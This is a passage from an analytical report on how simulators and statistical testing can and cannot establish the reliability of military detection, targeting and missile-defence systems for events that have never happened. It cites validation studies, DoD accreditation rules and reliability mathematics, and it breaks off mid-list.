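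Real test images can mislead too, if the simulator's builders had detailed knowledge of what is in them. The makers of SAMPLE based their computer models on the actual vehicles in the measured images, and refined them with notes and photographs from the recording campaign. They also shifted the measured images to line up with the simulated ones. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, took ten published training methods and removed these advantages:

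| Simulated training images | Real test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, lined up with the simulated images | 91% |
| SAMPLE | The same vehicles not lined up, plus other variants of two of them | 49% |
| Made from vehicle models found on the internet | MSTAR, from all directions | 27% |

The method that had reached 91 per cent scored only 20 per cent in the last test. The vehicle models from the internet had ordinary faults, such as a bulldozer that was 30 centimetres too long and held its blade in the wrong position, and a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle that had the radar properties of metal. The last test was also harder because it covered every direction, while SAMPLE covers less than a quarter of the circle. But a military developer who has to work from a few photographs of a foreign vehicle faces conditions closer to those in the last row than in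 the first. The problem was not visible during training, when every method appeared to learn normally from the simulated images.

### The Air Force targeting test

The best-known military example of a model failing under new conditions is from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program had worked well on data from one sensor, which searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

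The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, and the article reports no test in which it was right that often. Many models give each answer a confidence score, such as 0.9 for "missile". The score is useful if about 90 per cent of the answers scored 0.9 are right, but training does not guarantee this, least of all for inputs unlike the training data. Simpson worried more about the misplaced confidence than about the low accuracy, and attributed it to the wrong training data.

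The article doesn't give the number of images, the scoring rules or the program's accuracy under the original conditions. It discusses synthetic data as a possible remedy but doesn't say that this program was trained on any. The case is therefore evidence that a model can fail badly when conditions change, but only indirect evidence about simulators. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change caused the failure.

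Shaya has since tested the effect of viewing angle separately. Networks trained on images from some angles and tested at others got 57 per cent right on average when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away. This fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Adding more angles did not help when the total number of training images was fixed. The tasks differ, so the similarity between Shaya's 26 per cent and Simpson's 25 per cent is a coincidence, but the experiment shows that a change of angle alone can cause a failure of that size.

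### Where synthetic data helps

Synthetic data can work better than real data when the real data are too narrow. Camus and colleagues trained a model on measured images of one T-72 tank and tested it on other variants of the T-72, which differ in details such as their equipment. It recognised 71.6 per cent of them. Their best model, trained only on simulated images, recognised 77.2 per cent of the T-72s. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, the figures were 67.7 and 80.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the simulated images, because the model trained on them also used a more advanced training method. It still suggests that for a weapon with many versions, varied simulated images may be more useful than thorough measurements of a single example.

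Training on images from two simulators can also help. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) gave the same vehicle models and materials to two simulators that calculate radar echoes in different ways. On real MSTAR images, models trained on output from one simulator scored 80.6 per cent, those trained on output from the other scored 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both scored 87.9 per cent. The team got similar results in a blind test with another radar and other targets, where the people who made the simulated images had never seen the real ones. The company behind these studies develops both simulators, but the blind test is a good safeguard against unconscious tuning.

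The most encouraging result for the chemical detector comes from *Standoff chemical identification of harmful aerosols* (Mathews, Lalko and colleagues, 2026), in which an American team trained a neural network on simulated infrared spectra of about 100 chemicals, in droplets and particles of many sizes. The team then shone laser light through a chamber containing real benzyl fentanyl, a stand-in for the opioid fentanyl, and an oily mist like that from cooking. The network identified both substances, although the benzyl fentanyl changed the light by less than 1 per cent. For a cloud one metre thick, the lowest concentration it could identify was about a tenth of a lethal concentration or less.

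The team made the task easier in ways that other developers could copy. Software removed the signals of water vapour, carbon dioxide and methane before each spectrum reached the network, so the simulator did not have to reproduce them. The network worked from the slope of the spectrum, which depends less on particle size than the spectrum itself does. But the experiment also relied on conditions that would not exist at a base under attack: a steel chamber without wind or smoke, five minutes to measure the smallest amount, and background recordings made just before and after each release.

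Generated data can also extend a small set of real measurements. *Distributed Raman Spectrum Data Augmentation System Using Federated Learning* reports that a classifier of chemical agents performed better when trained on generated spectra than when trained on a small real set duplicated to the same size. The generated spectra added variety that duplicates could not, but the generator still had to learn from real spectra of the agents.

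### Remedies in training

Developers who don't know the right value of a setting can use domain randomisation, which varies the setting at random so that the model learns to work across the whole range. Camus and colleagues applied it to settings including the radar's resolution, its noise and the strength of the echo from the ground. A standard network scored between 25.5 and 43.1 per cent on real images, depending on how well the engineers had guessed the ground echo. With random settings it scored 50.5 per cent, and the engineers no longer had to guess. Adding adversarial training, in which software alters each training image slightly in the way most likely to cause a mistake, raised the score to 66.7 per cent. A larger network and averaging raised it to 75.3 per cent.

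Randomisation covers only the settings that someone has thought to include. The 2026 experiment on ground reflections used both techniques throughout, and the models still lost 8.5 percentage points when the reflections were missing. Camus and colleagues could add ground roughness to the randomised settings only because they had found the omission. When they did, individual models averaged 86.5 per cent, as good as the best single ground, without anyone needing to know which ground was best.

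One remedy for unrealistic backgrounds is to mix in real data, as the chemical detector's developers did with recordings from two bases. For rare events, however, the real data are uneven. There may be years of recordings of quiet air and many of older missile launches, but none of the new weapon. Shaya found that uneven data can make the missing types harder to recognise. When most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not, the network recognised those few only 9.0 per cent of the time at a 45-degree gap, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had such images. It mistook most images of those few for the types it had seen from that angle. A warning system trained on real data for old missiles and only simulated data for a new one might similarly label the new one as old.

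When real recordings of the target are scarce, developers also have to decide how to use them. Camus and colleagues concluded that their recordings seemed more useful for adjusting the simulator or checking the finished model than for training. A recording used to adjust the simulator is no longer independent evidence in the final test, so a programme with ten recordings has to divide them carefully between the two uses.

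Developers can also adapt the simulated images or the model to real conditions. Some have trained software to make simulated radar images look more like measured ones, and Camus and colleagues cite two studies that reached almost 95 per cent accuracy this way. But the software has to learn from real images, and it did not work for types of vehicle missing from those images. Another approach starts with a model already trained on many real radar images. Shaya tried one trained on about 180,000, but it relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and got only 16.8 per cent right in new scenes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey of the field, still lists the mismatch between simulated and measured data as a problem for future research.

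A more modest adaptation is to let the model leave a substance unidentified. The network that Mathews and colleagues built has a filter for spectra that match none of its chemicals, so it does not have to label an unfamiliar substance as a familiar one. On an air base, the filter would turn some confident mistakes into reports of an unknown substance. The commander would have to decide in advance whether to order masks on after such a report. Diesel fumes that the developers had never recorded could trigger the same report as easily as a new nerve agent.

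## How can anyone check a simulator of an event that has not happened?

The chemical detector's score of 92.5 per cent depends on a simulator of gas clouds. Engineers cannot check the simulator by releasing nerve agent over a base, but they can release a harmless gas over a similar airfield and compare its measured spread with the simulator's prediction. Testers of other military simulators also compare them with whatever live tests they can hold, and then have to argue that a simulator that matches those tests would also match the real event.

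### Accreditation for one use

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 requires users to describe in detail the purpose that an accreditation covers, known as the specific intended use. They have to state what kind of problem they want to solve, how they will run the simulator and what sort of output they need, and the record has to identify the version of the software. Manual 5000.102, DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds detailed rules for simulators whose results replace live data in an operational test. For the cloud simulator, the process might go like this:

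1. The operational test agency, which is independent of the developers, writes down the intended use and the largest error it will accept. It might want the concentration of four agents over open ground, up to two kilometres from the release, to within a factor of two.
2. Programmers verify the code. They might check, for example, that the simulated air contains as much gas as the simulated attacker released.
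3. The simulator's managers validate it against live releases of harmless gas, in conditions that cover as much of the intended use as possible.
4. The agency decides whether to accredit the simulator and lists its limitations.

Because the agency sets the acceptable error at the start, nobody can relax it after a disappointing comparison.

A simulator can be good for one purpose and useless for another. The cloud simulator might predict average concentrations well enough to plan an evacuation, yet miss the puffs and gaps that matter for testing a detector. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) gives an invented example in its modelling and simulation guidance, *M&S for Test and Evaluation*. Testers may use the "Big Weapon Model" to estimate how far a weapon misses its target in one developmental test, but the accreditation records that the model leaves out enemy countermeasures.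 If someone used it to study decoys, it would still produce a number, but a meaningless one. A new use needs a new accreditation, although testers can draw on the old evidence and concentrate on what has changed.

DOT&E also warns against averaging validation results across conditions. If the cloud simulator's concentrations are 40 per cent too high in calm air and 40 per cent too low in strong wind, its average error is zero even though it is wrong in both. Simulators that are accurate separately can still produce errors when connected. For example, a cloud simulator might produce one-minute averages while the sensor simulator that receives them needs a value for every second. Manual 5000.102 therefore requires testers to check the connections between simulators.

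### Comparing a prediction with a live test

The manual tells testers to predict the result of a live test, run the test, refine the simulator, and repeat. The prediction should come before the test because engineers who already know a result can often find simulator settings that reproduce it. For the same reason, DoD forbids validating a simulator on data that its developers used to create, fit or train it.

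The prediction is usually a range, since nobody can forecast the wind exactly. Suppose engineers run the cloud simulator 1,000 times with slightly different winds, and the middle 90 per cent of the predicted peak concentrations at one instrument fall between 60 and 140 units. They then release the gas, and the instrument measures a peak of 125. This result is consistent with the simulator's prediction, but many wrong simulators would also have predicted a range that includes 125.

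The table below compares a correct simulator with one whose predictions are always off by one standard deviation (about 24 units). It assumes that the results follow a bell curve and that the releases are independent.

| Chance that the results fall inside the range | One release | All of five | All of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct simulator | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| Simulator off by one standard deviation | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |

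One release hardly distinguishes the correct simulator from the wrong one. Five releases do better, but a rule that all five results must fall inside the range would reject the correct simulator 41 per cent of the time and accept the wrong one 22 per cent of the time. With twenty releases, engineers should expect about two results outside the range even if the simulator is correct. If there are none, they might suspect that the range is too wide. The manual calls for this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to decide in advance how many tests are enough.

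A simulator can also pass because its predictions are vague. A predicted range of 10 to 1,000 units would include almost any measurement, so the accreditation criteria have to limit the width of the range. The manual also distinguishes random error, which testers can reduce by collecting more samples, from systematic error, which more samples do not reduce. If an instrument always reads 10 per cent low, the average of its readings over a hundred releases will also be 10 per cent low.

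### Missile defence

An air force could probably afford twenty releases of harmless gas. Test intercepts of long-range missiles are much more expensive, and the United States attempted only about twenty with its homeland defense system between 1999 and the end of 2023. A little over half succeeded. Only two of the tests, in May 2017 and March 2019, used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. The interceptors also changed over those years, so the early tests are weaker evidence about the current interceptors.

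Engineers therefore try to learn as much as they can from each flight. Before the launch, they simulate it many times and record a predicted range for each quantity of interest, such as when a radar first detects the target. Afterwards, they re-create the flight in the simulator, replacing the planned conditions with the recorded ones, including the path the target actually took. For example, the radar might detect the target eight seconds later than predicted. If the re-created flight shows the same delay, the radar model is probably sound and the target flew differently from the plan. If it shows no delay, something in the radar model is probably wrong. Re-creation is good for finding faults, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the flight, because engineers can adjust the simulator until its results match the flight.

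The Missile Defense Agency then uses its simulators to cover raids that it cannot stage. The official simulated tests, called runs for record, count towards the system's evaluation, so the evaluation depends heavily on whether the simulators deserve their accreditation. The operational test office, DOT&E, assesses this every year. In its fiscal 2024 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the office concluded that the existing simulations were "not adequate to conduct operational assessments" of the system as a whole.

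The same report says that over 90 per cent of the models of sensors and other parts of the system in ground tests were accredited, but the exceptions included models of newer threats and of debris from earlier intercepts. When an interceptor destroys one warhead in a raid, it leaves a cloud of fragments, and the radars have to find the remaining warheads among them. A simulator with excellent radar models and unrealistic debris could be right about the first warhead but badly wrong about the second. DOT&E wrote that validating the debris models would require flight tests against targets with realistic payloads, but the agency often designed its flight tests to demonstrate a new capability, not to be operationally realistic.

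New threats are a problem because a threat model can take several years to develop. DOT&E had been reporting since fiscal 2021 that opponents were developing missiles faster than the agency could model them. DOT&E has since encouraged the agency to investigate parametric targets, whose features testers can vary to quickly explore many possible versions of a missile.

The agency had also been developing the End-to-End Digital Integrated System-level Simulation to model the whole defence in detail. It was meant to complement ground tests, which run in real time and had difficulty handling more complex models. The agency withdrew the project's funding in fiscal 2024. DOT&E warned that nobody could fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool (Sherman, *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, 7 February 2025).

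The next report, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2025, found that the agency had restored none of the money. It recommended that the agency fund a simulation of the whole system. Both reports named the same five main challenges. The first two were the need for realistic and emerging threats in flight and ground tests, and the need for an adequate, accredited set of connected simulations with well-understood limitations. The others were cyber-attack, coordination between the parts of the system, and outdated test ranges.

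There had been some progress. DOT&E reported that independent accreditation of the agency's models had sped up, although the Patriot system still had no accredited model. A trial run before a series of ground tests had also exposed many problems in connecting the simulators. In December 2024 DOT&E had rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received the money to replace one of the ships it needs for those tests, and part of the money for a second. It has begun to reorganise its programme around more frequent tests.

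But there was still little evidence from flights. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E listed only three test events in which crews fired interceptors at targets, all in regional defence. In the main homeland test, in June 2025, a new radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile, and the defence system then simulated the intercept. The agency also analysed how its systems had performed in real attacks, and DOT&E considered this analysis highly valuable. But those attacks did not involve intercontinental missiles, so they cannot provide the missing evidence for homeland defence.

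DOT&E still judged in both years that the homeland system had demonstrated it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. This is consistent with its criticism of the simulators, because the claim stays fairly close to what the flight tests had shown. A claim about dozens of missiles with advanced decoys would have to rest almost entirely on simulation.

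In November 2023 the US Army assessed a new air and missile defence radar in a three-day simulated battle. The approved test plan required accredited simulators, but the ones used had no accreditation, so DOT&E refused to accept the exercise as an adequate operational assessment. Without accreditation, nobody could tell how closely the data represented reality.

### Nuclear missiles and warheads

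US nuclear forces also have to work in an event that nobody can stage. The United States regularly launches its missiles without nuclear warheads and studies its warheads without exploding them. It has only once, in 1962, fired an operational ballistic missile with a live warhead and detonated the warhead.

Strategic Command's rules for these tests are in Instruction SI 526-01, *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*, dated June 2020. The public can read part of it in the Nautilus Institute's *United States Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01* (2025), but most remains classified. Hayes (2026) explains in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the armed forces first estimate each weapon's reliability and accuracy, and then run enough tests each year to detect a specified amount of deterioration. The released text omits the thresholds.

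Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) describes how the command tests land-based missiles. The command picks a missile from the deployed force at least 210 days before the launch. The missile's unit tests it within five days of taking it off alert, and may not repair or inspect it beforehand to help it pass. If the missile itself malfunctions, the testers record the failure, including whether it would have prevented a real launch, and the command picks another. If the missile passes, the unit ships it to a base in California, where a working missile crew launches it. Each year at least two of the re-entry vehicles, the cones that would carry the warheads, contain measuring instruments, and every other year one of these has to be a high-fidelity version.

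Testing missiles from the deployed force is much better than testing new ones from the factory, because it catches faults that develop in storage. The test is less realistic for the crew, who rehearse first and know they are going to California to launch a missile.

The results feed into a formula that planners use to estimate the chance that a weapon reaches its target. Hayes quotes it from the instruction, and in words it is

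chance of arrival = survival before launch × reliability × penetration of defences × clearing the terrain.

Test launches measure the second factor, which by definition excludes enemy action. They cannot measure how many missiles would survive a surprise attack or how many would get through an opponent's defences.

The formula also leaves out the crew who would have to launch the missile. The armed forces separately estimate the chance that a crew receives a valid order and carries it out in time. In Hayes's example, a missile is 90 per cent reliable and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, so the chance that both work is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent. He argues that leaving out the crew may give commanders too much confidence. Keeping a well-measured number apart from a much less certain one is reasonable, but planners who quote only the reliability figure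 should say that it omits the crew.

Nuclear warheads are a better comparison, because their certification relies heavily on simulators. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. For over thirty years after that, its weapons laboratories certified warheads with computer models, data from past tests and experiments on parts. Some of these experiments use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

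The laboratories summarise much of the evidence as a ratio of margin to uncertainty. A modern warhead has two stages, and the first must release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose it needs to release at least 100 units and the engineers expect 130. The margin is 30. If the combined uncertainty in the two figures is 15, then

margin ÷ uncertainty = 30 ÷ 15 = 2.

If ageing reduced the expected energy to 120 and doubts about old plutonium raised the uncertainty to 20, the ratio would fall to 1. The warhead would then only just work in the worst case the engineers consider plausible. They could increase the margin, for example by replacing the warhead's tritium gas more often, or reduce the uncertainty with more experiments.

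The same ratio can be useful for the chemical detector. Suppose 100 units of agent are dangerous, the detector needs 20 units to raise the alarm in mild, clean air, and the uncertainty is 30 units. The margin is 80 and the ratio about 2.7. In freezing air full of exhaust fumes, the detector needs four times as much agent, or 80 units. The margin drops to 20 and the ratio to about 0.7, so the detector might miss a dangerous cloud. The ratio shows this weakness, which an average detection rate would hide.

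The ratio is not a probability. The uncertainty estimate depends partly on expert judgment and cannot include an effect that nobody has thought of. The warhead laboratories reduce the risk of missing such an effect by staying close to designs that worked in past explosions and by having experts from different laboratories review each other's work. Missile defence engineers have no comparable record of full-scale attacks. They also have to allow for an opponent who changes the missile, whereas nobody outside the laboratories can alter the inside of an American warhead.

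### From tested to untested conditions

Critics of simulation say that agreement at a few tested points does not extend to untested ones. Twenty flights cover very few of the possible combinations of range, decoys, jamming, weather and number of missiles. A simulator could match all twenty and still be wrong about a raid with new decoys. In the US, DOT&E lists using results outside the conditions for which a simulator was validated as a common mistake, and DoD tells testers to collect live data so as to minimise extrapolation. The test agency may have to refuse to accredit a simulator for conditions that have no live data.

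Defenders answer that well-understood physics and separate tests of the parts can carry the inference. The manual accepts both arguments, provided that the testers understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. For the flight of a missile, this is a strong answer. Ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance an object can travel after its engine stops is

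*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1,400 metres per second the range is about 200 kilometres, and at 1,700 it is about 295. Testers who had confirmed those two figures could safely predict about 245 kilometres for 1,550 metres per second without launching anything. They could also go beyond the tested speeds. At 2,000 metres per second the formula gives 408 kilometres, and physics also predicts how far off the formula will be: the curvature of the Earth adds about 3 per cent.

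*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) likewise gives the impact point of a ballistic missile as an example of a sound prediction, because the prediction relies on known physical laws and directly relevant data. It recommends more scrutiny for military software that makes predictions without such a basis.

Tests of separate parts give good but less secure grounds for trusting a simulator. Engineers can fire a rocket motor on a test stand, heat a nose cone in a laboratory and point a radar at satellites, but to combine the results they have to know how the parts affect each other. If two radars each fail 5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.25 per cent of the time. If the same jamming or software fault causes every failure, they fail together 5 per cent of the time, twenty times as often. Tests of each radar alone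 would not reveal the difference. DOT&E therefore considers it more important to validate the whole system in its environment than to validate every part.

Decoys and debris are harder to simulate than the missile's flight, although they obey the same physics. A simulator can calculate how a balloon shaped like a warhead drifts and reflects radar waves, but only if its users know the balloon's shape, material and spin, which opponents keep secret. Testers can simulate thousands of possible balloons and may learn which kinds would fool the defence, but they cannot use physics to work out which kind an opponent has built.

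For human decisions and enemy tactics, the defenders' answer is weak. No equation can predict how long a commander will take to believe a warning, and drills are a poor guide. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few combat models have been adequately validated unless they were based on physics. Commanders receive the other models anyway. Even weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, although the weather follows known laws and there is a long record of measurements. Past exercises and wars provide some data on enemy tactics, but they become less useful for predicting an opponent's next move as the opponent learns from them.

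Command systems are partly physical, but in 1987 the physicist Ashton Carter, later US Secretary of Defense, argued that no single number could usefully summarise their wartime performance. According to Hayes, Carter pointed out that connections would come and go as explosions disturbed radio signals, aircraft moved out of range and generators ran out of fuel, and that crews would improvise. So although Strategic Command grades a peacetime connection rate of 99 per cent as fully satisfactory for one of its launch links, that rate is poor evidence of how often the link would connect during an attack.

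Language models can now play the people in a simulation, but *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that testers cannot measure the accuracy of such simulations in the usual way when the simulated events never happen. The simulated people may behave plausibly, but plausible behaviour is much easier to produce than an accurate prediction.

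A simulator with people in it can still be useful if testers do not ask it to predict what the people will do. Manual 5000.102 suggests sensitivity analysis, which means varying an uncertain input to see how much the result changes, as one option when there are no live data. On the air base, testers could vary the time a crew takes to pass on a chemical alarm from 40 seconds to ten minutes. If the simulated cloud reaches the barracks after four minutes and people need one minute to put on their masks, the crew has at most three minutes, including the time the detector takes to react. This deadline comes from the movement of the gas, which the engineers can check with harmless releases. Testers still would not know whether a frightened crew would meet the deadline. The commander could shorten the delay by connecting the detector directly to the base's sirens, but each false alarm would then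 send everyone for their masks.

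## How much can simulated tests prove about a rare event?

Suppose the developers fix the chemical detector's weakness in cold air. The testers then run it on 299 new simulated attacks, drawn at random from the conditions they consider plausible, and it catches all of them. It may still have a fault, because a detector that misses one simulated attack in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of catching all 299.

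### Counting runs without a failure

To find out how high the failure rate could be, testers calculate how easily an imperfect detector would have passed. If a detector fails each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, its chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

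For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 299 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 support "below 0.1 per cent". A claim ten times as strong needs about ten times as many runs. Failures also raise the number required, so testers who see one miss need 473 runs to support "below 1 per cent".

The 95 per cent means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. That chance would also depend on how good the detector seemed likely to be before the test.

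The runs have to be independent, and this is easy to get wrong. The earlier test of the detector used 480 simulated attacks, but they came from only 24 combinations of conditions, each inserted into 20 stretches of recorded air. If the detector had not failed in any of the 480, the formula would have given a bound of 0.6 per cent. But if the conditions almost entirely decide whether the detector fails, the repeats add very little, so the test is worth about 24 runs and the bound is 12 per cent. Even that is generous, because the testers chose the 24 combinations for variety rather than at random.

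### Claims of very high reliability

In 1993 two papers applied this kind of arithmetic to software on which lives depend. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and using 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years. Fixing faults during testing did not help enough. Extrapolating from one program whose bugs had been removed one by one, Butler and Finelli predicted that 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet the limit, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

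Their calculation is more encouraging for systems that rarely have to act. If the system received one input a month and testers could run each test in a tenth of a second, the average wait would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A warning system that faces an attack once in decades acts even more rarely, so a few thousand simulated attacks can support a useful claim about it. Butler and Finelli cautioned that each test of a slow system usually takes longer, and that testers also need time to check each answer.

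Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of a program and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

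After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. An assessor who already trusts the program can claim more, but most of the extra confidence comes from that trust. In one example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The assessor essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test starts.

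They also described the testing of a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the program's current average time between failures. By the 130th, it was 70 times the average at that point, because the early tests had already found the faults that caused frequent failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers should not simply add a detector's clean runs from before a repair to those from after it.

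Later Bayesian work aims to make the starting beliefs easier to defend by having the assessor make only one or two statements about the software and assuming the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was an early step. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that test runs are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure.

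A simple case shows how much such methods can add. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a program has no faults, and has no view about how often it would fail if it had any. The program then passes 299 runs. The worst case is now a failure rate of about 1 in 300, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would be less likely to cause one on the next run. Even then, the chance that the next run fails is at most about 1 in 16,000. An assessor who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put that chance at 1 in 301 after the same 299 passes.

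Almost all of that improvement comes from the initial belief. That belief may be reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, if engineers can check every line, but not for a learned detector, which will inevitably miss some faint clouds.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject about twenty years after their original paper. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Computers had become fast and cheap enough for very long simulated tests, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether testers could trust the equipment that ran the tests and the source of the correct answers.

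### Why more runs do not close the gap to reality

The same calculation can include doubts about the simulator. Suppose freezing, fume-filled air accounts for 5 per cent of simulated attacks but would account for 15 per cent of real ones, and the simulator is otherwise perfect. The total variation distance, *d*, between simulated and real conditions is then 10 percentage points, or 0.1. This distance is the largest difference between the probability of any group of inputs in the simulator and its probability in reality. It is 0 if the simulator matches reality exactly and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

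If the detector always responds identically to identical inputs, there is a fixed group of inputs on which it fails. The simulated failure rate is the probability of that group in the simulator, and the real failure rate is its probability in reality. By the definition of *d*, these cannot differ by more than *d*, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*.

The testers can replace the simulated failure rate with its 95 per cent upper bound. With *d* = 0.1, they get:

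| Runs without a failure | Upper bound in the simulator | Upper bound in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 15% |
| 299 | 1% | 11% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10.01% |

Going from 299 runs to 2,995 lowers the real bound by less than one percentage point, and no number of runs can bring it below 10 per cent. Halving *d* would lower the bound after 299 runs to 6 per cent. A team that has already done a few hundred clean runs should therefore usually spend its money on comparing the simulator with real measurements.

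The real failure rate could be that high. Suppose 10 per cent of real attacks come with both smoke and a power cut, a combination that the simulator never produces. A detector that always fails under those conditions will miss at least 10 per cent of real attacks, even if it catches every simulated one. But *d* is only a worst case. If the simulator gets the wind wrong in a way that does not affect the detector, the distance may be large while the real failure rate is low.

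"Identical inputs" has to include everything that affects the response, such as the sensor's age and its earlier samples. The bound still holds for software that uses random numbers, as long as its chance of failing depends only on those inputs. But the bound can become too loose to be useful if the system can distinguish a test from a real event, because whatever reveals the test is part of the input. For example, if every simulated attack is slightly smoother than any real one, *d* is 1 and the bound is 100 per cent.

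Simulation alone cannot measure *d*, because *d* is a comparison between the simulator and something outside it. Testers who have real recordings can train a second program to distinguish them from simulated ones. When half the examples are real, the best possible program is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2, which is 55 per cent if *d* is 0.1, barely better than guessing. If a program is right 80 per cent of the time on a large new sample, *d* is therefore about 0.6 or more.

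This gives only a minimum for *d*, but a guarantee requires a maximum. A program may fail to tell the recordings apart because it is poor at the task. For an attack that has never happened, there are no real recordings to give the program, so testers have to argue from physics that *d* is no larger for the attack than for harmless gas.

Testers can correct for differences that they know about. In the earlier test, the detector missed 70 per cent of the attacks in freezing, fume-filled air and 1.8 per cent of the others. If 40 per cent of attacks on an Arctic base would come in such air, the expected share of missed attacks there is

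0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 1.8% = 29%.

The same test results give under 2 per cent for a desert base that never has such air. This is called reweighting, and it requires some tests in every kind of condition. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, make the same point about experiments on digital products. If a trial of an AI coding assistant covers only debugging, no amount of data from it will show how well the assistant moves a company's code to a new system. They consider simulation vital for self-driving cars because it reduces exposure to risk, but warn that leaving out rare real situations can be catastrophic.

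### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Plain sampling means drawing scenarios with the probabilities that testers have assigned to them and counting the failures. When failures are rare even in the simulator, this wastes nearly all the runs on successes. For a small failure rate *p*, the typical relative error after *n* runs is 1/√(*np*). PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for a statistics library, derives from this that an error of 10 per cent takes about 100/*p* runs, or a million runs for a failure that happens once in 10,000. That many runs might take an afternoon with a simple gas model, but could take years with a detailed missile defence simulation.

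Importance sampling runs dangerous scenarios more often than they are expected to occur, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If testers expect scenario *x* with probability *P*(*x*) but run it with probability *S*(*x*), the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*S*(*x*) over all the runs that fail.

Suppose testers think that one attack in 1,000 will come in extreme cold with heavy fumes. The detector misses 10 per cent of those attacks and no others, so its true failure rate in the simulator is 1 in 10,000. The testers do 2,000 runs and use the extreme conditions in half of them. They see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

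100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001,

which is correct. The typical error is about 10 per cent, the same as from a million runs of plain sampling.

The method depends on the probabilities that the testers assign. If the extreme conditions actually occur in one attack in 100, the real failure rate is ten times the estimate. The runs would look the same, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. Testers also have to include some runs of every condition in which the detector might fail. If the detector also failed in sandstorms and they never simulated one, the estimate would be too low.

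DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to reduce that second risk. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment, first uses adaptive sampling to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It then takes some test runs from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, in case it has misplaced the boundary. These runs give an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. DNV tried the method on a simulated car's cruise control and a simulated drone, and got tighter bounds than with plain sampling. It notes that the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed operating conditions are right.

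Splitting, a technique from 1951, does not require testers to know where the failures are. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For the detector, this might be the strongest signal during an attack divided by the level that triggers the alarm. A ratio below 1 is a missed attack. Following the steps in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), testers would:

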